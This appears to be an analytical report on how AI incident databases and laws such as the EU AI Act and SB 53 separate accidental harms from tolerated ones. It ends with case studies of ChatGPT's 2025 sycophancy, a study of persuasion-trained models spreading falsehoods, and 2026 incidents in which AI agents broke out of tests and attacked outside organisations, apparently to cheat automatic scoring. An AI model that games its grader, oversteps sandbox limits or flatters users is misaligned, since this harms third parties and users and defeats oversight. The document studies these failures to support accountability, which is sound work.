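"Expected" is closer in meaning to knowledge than to purpose. After the refusal in December, the dieting harm was an expected outcome of pursuing advertising revenue, so it was intentional by MIT's definition but not by CSET's. The fuller guidance on the AI Incident Database is less clear. Its example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive, and it says unintentional risks reflect "unintended consequences", a phrase that could include a side effect managers foresaw and accepted.

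The database also shows MIT's categories applied to 988 actual incidents. Of these, 560 are classed as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as neither. But the main cause is listed as a human in only 281 incidents and as "other" in eight, so at least 127 must be classed as both intentional and caused mainly by AI. The fields don't show whose goal the harm served.

Scams make this ambiguity worse because the scammer intends the harm. If an annotator marks a scam ad as intentional, the label describes the scammer's intent and leaves out that of the company that sold the ad space. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* shows that fraud and intentional incidents have each made up a growing share of all incidents since 2021, but this doesn't show that companies are choosing harm more often.

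The question about timing doesn't help tell an accident from a tolerated harm, because it covers only whether a system was in use. The video app's harm was "post-deployment" both when it was an accident and when it was tolerated.

Language models now do much of this sorting. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. On the causal questions, every model matched the experts' agreed answers more often than the experts had originally matched each other. With only ten incidents, this is weak evidence of accuracy. It also measures how well models read news reports, since the experts weren't allowed to use outside information. Even a model that reads an article as well as an expert can't tell what a manager knew if that information isn't in the article.

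### One harm, filed twice

The OECD's incident monitor includes an entry, *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads*, on the scam ads that Meta's internal documents described. The entry is marked as AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. It mentions "insufficient blocking thresholds and business decisions", but attributes the harm to the system's "use and malfunction (or underperformance)".

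If Meta set the threshold for a ban at 95%, a system that doesn't ban an advertiser with a 90% estimated chance of fraud hasn't malfunctioned. "Underperformance" is a more defensible label, since a better classifier would have been more certain about more of the fraudsters. The entry's fields list consumers as the people affected, economic harm as the type of harm, and anomaly detection as the system's task. No field records a decision, so a researcher who searches by field wouldn't see the words "business decisions".

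Here is a short form for the same case, completed first as an accident and then as a choice:

| Field | Filed as an accident | Filed as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | People lost money to scams advertised on Meta's platforms | The same |
| Cause | Software failed to recognise fraudulent advertisers | Meta banned only near-certain fraudsters and limited the revenue that enforcement could cost |
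| What the company knew | Not recorded | Staff had estimated the number of scam ads and the income from them |
| Remedy | A more accurate classifier | A lower threshold, no revenue limit, or identity checks for all advertisers |
| Sign of success | The classifier misses fewer scams in tests | Users see fewer scams, even if revenue falls |

An engineer at another company who read the first version would probably start improving a classifier, which could help a lot. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudsters, and a perfect classifier identifies the 900 who are, putting them all above the threshold. If each brought in $300,000 every six months, banning them could still cost $270 million, twice the $135 million that Meta's enforcement team was reportedly allowed to lose. If that limit was binding, which Meta denies, the team would have to stop after banning about 450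 of them.

A regulator who read only the first version might ask for the classifier's error rate, see it improve and close the file. The second version would lead the regulator to ask who set the limit and why. But it relies on documents picked by reporters, and it might lead a reader to demand a much lower threshold without considering the honest businesses that Meta would then ban. The two descriptions of the cause are compatible, and a good form would have room for both.

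### Whether a system that works can trigger a report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some incidents to the authorities. Under Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it causes one of four results, even indirectly:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
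- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Since the definition mentions malfunctioning separately, "incident" presumably also covers harm from a system that works as designed. But this isn't explicit in the Act, and the European Commission's draft guidance can be read either way. *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, by the law firm Hunton, lists misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples, all of which are failures. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports another example, biased credit scoring that systematically excludes certain groups. A scoring model can do that while predicting default exactly as its lender intended. If the exclusion broke EU law on fundamental rights, the lender's motive wouldn't affect the duty to report it.

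A bigger limitation is that the duty in *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies only to providers of "high-risk" systems. The Act's list includes credit scoring and software for targeting job ads, but not social media feeds or the auctions that carry scam ads. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, so lenders probably have another year before the duty applies to them.

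Article 73 generally requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner if someone died. To meet that deadline, the company has to establish when it learned of the harm. An investigator needs the same date to tell an accident from a choice.

American state laws have a narrower purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest general-purpose models. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

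1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
2. a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

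A model working as designed could trigger a report under the second heading, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon when asked. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in one of a few listed ways. A feed that harms teenagers one at a time doesn't qualify, even if its managers clearly chose to keep it.

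New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, but shortens the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Under these laws too, the obstacles to reporting an ordinary profitable harm are its scale and the type of system, not the lack of a malfunction. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could notice, before anyone is hurt, that a developer has accepted a serious risk, whereas an incident report can only come afterwards.

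### Assessing the design instead of the incident

The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to feeds and advertising because its requirements apply even without an incident. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from "the design or functioning" of their services, including illegal content and harm to minors or to people's mental well-being. The assessment must consider how they recommend posts and select ads. Platforms must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce these risks, such as changing an algorithm, and pay for an independent audit.

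If the video app were that large, its owners couldn't leave the dieting videos out of the assessment by arguing that the ranking model was working properly. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding of this kind against TikTok, saying that the company hadn't adequately assessed the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay and similar features could do, and that users could easily dismiss its time-limit tools.

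A company can still hide that it rejected a fix under the Act. It writes the assessment itself, so it can call the fix disproportionate. It can also leave the fix out, because the Act doesn't expressly require a list of rejected fixes. The published version can also omit confidential information. But companies have to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request, so an investigator may be able to find out what the managers saw.

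### Blame-free reporting

People who expect punishment have a good reason not to report. Aviation dealt with this after an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, D.C., in 1974. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning hadn't reached the pilots who crashed. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, the space agency, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report a violation within ten days. The MIT AI Risk Repository credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power.

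The argument for doing the same with AI is strong when the harm is an accident. The video app's support team might have passed on the complaints in May if nobody had feared being blamed for them. Other companies could then have checked their own feeds months before the newspaper story.

The main objection is that a company could use such a system to avoid penalties for a harm it chose to continue. If reporting a harm brought immunity, the video app could report the dieting videos in September, refuse the fix in December and keep the $40 million. A pilot who misreads a chart gains nothing and may die, so learning about the danger is usually enough to make pilots want to avoid it, but a company that profits from a harm may understand it fully and still prefer to continue.

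Aviation's rules already treat deliberate violations differently from inadvertent ones. The American waiver applies only to violations that were "inadvertent and not deliberate", and excludes crimes and accidents. EU aviation law withholds protection from gross negligence and wilful violations. Aviation investigators also consider management's role. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on a scheme by Shappell and Wiegmann for analysing human error, which starts with the unsafe act and works back through supervision to organisational influences such as budgets.

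A similar rule for AI could protect the analyst who reports a harm. It could also protect the company while it looks for a fix in good faith, but not if it later refuses to adopt one. SB 53 already protects some employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks. However, managers who expect a refusal to count against them might discourage engineers from developing a fix in the first place. A regulator could partly address this by asking what the company had spent looking for one.

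### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission is using its powers under the AI Act to investigate incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe as unwanted. The inquiries, first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concern AI agents that hacked into outside organisations during tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and formally requested information.

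The Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers should show what each company did after learning of the incidents. The questions, as reported, don't cover who knew beforehand that the test environments were weak or why the tests went ahead, but a formal investigation could look into both. Proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

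The companies may be able to argue that the EU AI Act didn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but in the Act that phrase refers to planned trials with human participants and official approval. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test is in the real world but isn't part of such a trial.

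The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, so its application to unreleased models is unsettled. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned researchers not to rely too heavily on the exceptions. The Commission's reading better fits a law meant to prevent loss of control, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it, but a court may decide that the wording doesn't cover unreleased models.

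The uncertainty also makes it hard to interpret a missing report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI filed. Yet the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have hidden something, overlooked a duty or thought that it had none.

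Gori also raised a question about EU product liability law, which gives manufacturers a possible defence if a product left their control against their will. It is unclear whether a company need only say it didn't want an AI system to escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the escape. Examining what the company did is a much better way to separate accidents from choices, because almost any company can truthfully say it didn't want the harm.

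### Fields for a better form

A form can record the facts that bear on intent without asking anyone to pick a label. Here is how the video app's form might look on the day of the refusal:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First warning, and who received it | 1 May: complaints had doubled; support team |
| First knowledge of the cause, and who had it | 10 September: analyst and head of ranking |
| Size of the harm, and how the company measured it | 200 million exposures a year; analyst's estimate |
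| Fixes considered, with effect and cost | One tested: 60 million fewer exposures a year, for $40 million |
| Decision, date and decision-maker | Rejected on 10 December by the launch review |
| Reason for refusal | "Effect on users not established" |
| Date of next review | None |
| Anyone else who intended the harm | Nobody known |

Readers could classify the case from these entries whether they care about purpose or knowledge. The last field would keep a scammer's intent separate from the company's.

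People outside the company would often have to write "unknown", which is more accurate than "unintentional". The company might avoid investigating so that it never has to record when it first knew of the harm. The form should therefore also record when the company last checked for the harm and how it checked. An investigator who saw "never checked" beside a long list of complaints would know where to start.

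A lawyer will probably have reviewed the stated reason for refusal, but it is still useful because an investigator can compare it with the company's other decisions. As the case develops, the company should add new entries without replacing the old ones. If it adopts the fix in March, the form should show that decision below the December refusal, with both dates.

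## What the distinction implies for predictions about AI labs

Knowing whether past harms were accidents or choices also helps predict future ones. An AI lab, meaning a company that develops advanced models, might release a dangerous system because it doesn't know about the danger, because it knows but expects to profit anyway, or because it knows but believes that holding back would only give the business to a rival. Each of these is a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, how, and why. A forecaster who assumes the wrong one will probably recommend a remedy that does little good.

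| The lab is | What an investigator would expect to find | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No test for the danger, surprised staff, and a quick response once they learn of it, even if it costs money | Research and testing |
| Knowing | Warnings that reached managers, workable fixes that they turned down, and the same conduct when the lab is well ahead of its rivals | Liability, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers |
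| Cornered | The same warnings, but with rivals mentioned in the minutes, more caution when the lab's lead grows, and support for rules that bind everyone | Coordination, through agreements or laws that slow all labs together |

The cornered lab is an example of structural risk, though its managers still decide to ship. It is hard to distinguish from a knowing lab because any lab that wants to ship has a reason to blame its competitors. Managers' actions when the pressure eases are better evidence than their statements about it. General statements in favour of regulation are also weak evidence, unless the lab supports a specific rule that would work against its own interests.

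### When it pays to ship

A simple condition describes a lab that cares only about its own gains and losses. It ships if

gain > probability of harm × size of harm × share of the harm that the lab bears

The gain is whatever the lab gets by shipping compared with holding back. Suppose that a release would earn $500 million and has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, of which the lab would bear 5% through damages and lost business:

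1% × $200 billion × 5% = $100 million

In this example, the lab ships because it would bear less than 25% of the total expected harm of $2 billion. If its share were 25% or more, it would hold back.

Courts may be unable to raise the share that far. A lab with $10 billion in assets can't pay more than 5% of a $200 billion harm, however strict the law is. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after smaller accidents was meant to close this gap.

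The condition uses the probability that the lab believes, which may be wrong. Here are the losses that the lab would expect if it thought the chance of harm was 1% or only 0.1%:

| | Lab bears 5% | Lab bears everything |
|---|---|---|
| Lab believes 0.1% | $10 million: ships | $200 million: ships |
| Lab believes 1% | $100 million: ships | $2 billion: holds back |

Neither full liability nor better testing works alone here. Full liability doesn't stop a lab that underestimates the danger, although it does give the lab a reason to pay for better tests. A lab that bears only 5% of the harm would learn of the danger from better tests and release the system anyway.

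Competition can increase the gain from shipping. If the lab would also lose $3 billion to a rival by holding back, the gain from shipping is $3.5 billion, and the lab ships even if it bears the whole $2 billion. Liability can still work if the rival faces it too, because then both labs have a reason to hold back and neither needs to fear losing customers to the other. It works badly if the rival is in a country where victims can't sue.

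Some labs argue instead that a dangerous technology is coming anyway and that it's better for a careful company to lead. If only one product will reach the market, and the rival's has a 2% chance of causing the harm while the lab's has a 1% chance, the lab halves the risk by shipping its own. The argument is valid, but every lab can claim to be more careful than its rivals, and those claims can't all be true.

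The condition predicts what a self-interested lab will do, which can differ from what it should do. If users would get $5 billion of benefit that the lab can't charge them for, the release does more good than harm on average, yet a lab bearing all of the harm would withhold it. Managers also care about things other than money. The probability of a disaster that has never happened is a guess. A lab that bears 5% of the harm withholds the release only if it puts the chance of harm at 5% or more, while a lab that bears all of it withholds at 0.25%. Honest people in the same company could easily make estimates that far apart.

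### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety competing teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

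How much a team will risk depends on its enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses

safety = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and the teams' enmity, *e*, both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, they take full precautions.

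If every team knows every capability, the leading team chooses

safety = lead over the second team / e, up to a maximum of 1

A leader that is 0.2 ahead takes full precautions if its enmity is 0.2, but chooses a safety level of only 0.2 if its enmity is 1. If it chose a higher level, the team behind it would cut its own precautions and overtake it.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that a race can become more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because teams that know the race is close cut nearly all their precautions. With two teams and μ and *e* equal to 1, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when both teams learn their positions.

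This result applies only to information about who is ahead, so it isn't an argument against testing and publishing the results. Every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, so the model leaves out labs that could learn this from research. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that teams can't make binding agreements. But a lab whose customers want reliable products may gain some business from safety work, and governments can impose rules on everyone. The model is still useful for identifying which facts to look for: the size of the leader's lead, the number of serious competitors and how much each would hate to see another win.

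### ChatGPT's flattery in 2025

OpenAI's experience with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has elements of all three threat models. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

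The cause was partly a proxy objective. OpenAI trains a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had called such behaviour an unintended side effect of trying to be useful and supportive.

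Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether those impressions alone justified holding the update back, and launched it because the users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

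*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a less flattering account. The version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, made users more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In its own account, OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing.

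If testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, the launch was an accident, though probably a negligent one, since Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. If managers had read a discussion of the actual problem and launched anyway, that is closer to recklessness. OpenAI's response fits better with a lab that didn't know about the problem. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after launch and began a full rollback on the Monday, giving up a version that had increased daily use. But users were publicly mocking the update by then, so concern for their welfare wasn't the only reason to withdraw it.

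#### The version that replaced it

The rollback didn't end the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a March version that was among "the last couple of" updates its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG instead of returning to an earlier model because GG was better at maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore knew of the flaw, had an alternative and kept the model for its other abilities.

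Whether OpenAI knowingly tolerated the worst consequences is less clear. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't show how often sycophancy was the cause. Altman had forwarded some strange emails from users to his staff in March, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher (not the Krueger who objected to the word "accident"), said some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had worked on the risks of an earlier companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Her warnings show that people at the company understood the general danger, but not that the managers in April 2025 had them in mind.

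In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. The company then estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That would be 560,000 people, though many may have had those symptoms before they used ChatGPT.

#### The engagement goal

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

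This is what we would expect to read at a cornered lab, but the memo doesn't show that OpenAI gave up any specific protection to reach the goal. Altman said that month that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said OpenAI looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. People do return partly because it is useful, but they also return to a chatbot that flatters them. An investigator would want to see how designs scored on daily use and on safety after October, and which ones OpenAI launched when the two scores conflicted.

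Eight state attorneys general make a stronger accusation in lawsuits filed in October 2026. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If they are right, flattery was a way to make money, as upsetting users was for the anger feed. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said training had produced the flattery by mistake. Both accounts could be true if they apply to different dates.

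Internal records may help to settle whether a harm was an accident or a choice. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June, 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention. Staffing is also worth checking. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

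OpenAI promised after the rollback to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This is a good remedy for an unaware lab. Whether it works on a lab under competitive pressure depends on what managers do when blocking a launch would mean losing users.

### Models that learned to win customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether this kind of problem appears when a company trains a model to win over an audience. It used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. A second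 method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

In their main results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

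The table compares models before and after training with text feedback. The gains are percentage points above the 50% win rate an untrained model would have against itself. The sales and election figures combine different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point sales gain, for example, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, not 14.0%. The percentages for harmful content are relative increases, often from low starting points.

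| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Type of falsehood | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8%, 5.5% |

In the last row, training made the model more popular and more truthful. But even small increases in misleading claims can matter at scale. A shop that generated a million sales pitches with the Llama model would publish about 3,200 more misleading ones after training than before. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

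El and Zou tested whether the gains were real by showing people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained model. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This confirms that the model had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that its falsehoods were the reason.

The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, which the researchers described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18.0% and populism by 19.3%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The effect therefore seems real for some kinds of content, but it depends on the audience.

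El and Zou present this as a race to the bottom among competitors. Their experiment is better evidence about proxy objectives than about competition, because a company with no competitors could train a model on customers' preferences in the same way and might get the same falsehoods. Such a company's remedy is to test for falsehoods before launch. Competition matters later, if a company finds falsehoods and fears that a more honest model would lose sales to rivals.

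The researchers also found a safeguard when they tried to train one of OpenAI's own models through its commercial service, which rejected the election task. They found no similar restriction on training models for sales or social media engagement, so the safeguard's designers had anticipated only part of the problem.

### The break-ins of 2026

The same condition applies to the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' computers. Neither company was trying to make money, but running such tests with weak supervision can save time, and the value of that time counts as the gain.

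In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI says that its models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which judges the actions by the developer's own aims. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. The investigators didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so their findings classify only the agents' conduct, not the company's.

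To judge the company, we need to know what its staff had noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The main attack began on 8 July.

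Some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were escaping their restrictions, though nothing in these accounts shows that anyone expected an attack on another company. Negligence seems the safest description, but recklessness is possible if the people who let the test continue understood how serious the escape was. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing over the attack and alleges that the company withheld details of other incidents.

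In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet and the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had recklessly pursued their tasks. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what its model claimed to believe. An investigator who relies only on a manager's stated reasons can make the same mistake.

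Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe, which is consistent with the lab being unaware of the risk. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 test transcripts to 481 million records and published a classification less favourable to its models than the first one. But it now knows of the risk, so it can't call the same behaviour a surprise if it happens again. Its newer models acted harmfully less often in a simulated version of the worst incident, though still at what the company called concerning rates. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and points to additional safeguards on its released models. If those safeguards fail, the question will be whether that judgment was reasonable.

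### Signs from autumn 2026

Later evidence makes it harder to describe either lab as unaware. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many staff no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some believe the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

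The article is evidence that concerned people work at both labs, but not that the managers share their estimates of the danger. A cautious lab would also hold a model back from the public. But doing so removes only some of the risk, as Anthropic acknowledged, and the summer's break-ins happened during internal tests.

Anthropic's risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. In its October review of the report, METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the risk will grow as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. A lab that trains a much stronger model without improving them would be taking a risk that an auditor had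 pointed out.

The review also supports using audits. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who had only the public version would have been too optimistic.

The best evidence of restraint came on 30 November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

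A lab that cared only about immediate profit would be unlikely to delay like this, although a better reputation or fewer lawsuits might recover some of the cost. The delay also shows that Anthropic had some freedom to wait while its rivals carried on. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That may be partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

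The pause is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's motives than about how much safer anyone will be. It shows that the company will accept some loss, but not how much it would accept if a rival were about to overtake it. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing the development of advanced AI. If it is sincere, it should delay much longer under a binding agreement than it has been willing to alone. If governments offered such an agreement and the company looked for reasons to refuse, the cornered explanation would be much less believable.

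### How far the evidence from advertising platforms carries over

Meta's documents are the fullest record of how a technology company trades harm against income, and they are most useful for predicting what AI labs will do with consumer chatbots. OpenAI compares versions in A/B tests and tracks how often people return, much as Facebook did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many of the people OpenAI hired came from companies that try to keep users on a screen for as long as possible. For decisions about a chatbot's personality, we should expect some launch reviews like the one for posts that users called "bad for the world", where staff dropped a more effective fix because it led people to open the app less often.

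The comparison with social media can be weaker for a lab that sells subscriptions. A feed shows more advertisements to someone who scrolls for another hour, while a subscriber who talks to a chatbot for another hour pays nothing extra and uses more computing power. The lab still has an incentive to increase usage, because it wants the subscriber to renew and may want to impress investors, and advertising would strengthen that incentive. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI postponed its advertising plans in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. In that case, competition delayed the business model that would have made OpenAI most like Meta. Whether it also made ChatGPT better for users depends on what OpenAI counted as an improvement.

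Meta's record is a much poorer guide to catastrophic risks. No lab can run an A/B test on a catastrophe, so its files are less likely to contain a fix whose effect and cost are known. We can therefore infer little from a lack of damning memos about extreme risks, and forecasters should give more weight to how a lab responds to uncertain warnings.

Meta's managers could expect strangers to lose money to scams, whereas a large enough AI disaster would also hurt the people who caused it. That gives an AI lab's managers a strong personal reason for caution, but only if they believe the warning and think holding back would prevent the disaster. A manager who expects a rival to build the same system next month may see little to gain from waiting.

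Labs also sell to different customers. A business that buys a programming assistant can check its work and cancel the contract if it cheats, so much of the loss from that kind of failure falls on the lab. A lonely user may never notice that a chatbot's flattery is doing harm, and may even prefer a more harmful version. Meta's record is therefore a better guide to how a lab will treat the lonely user than to how it will treat the business.
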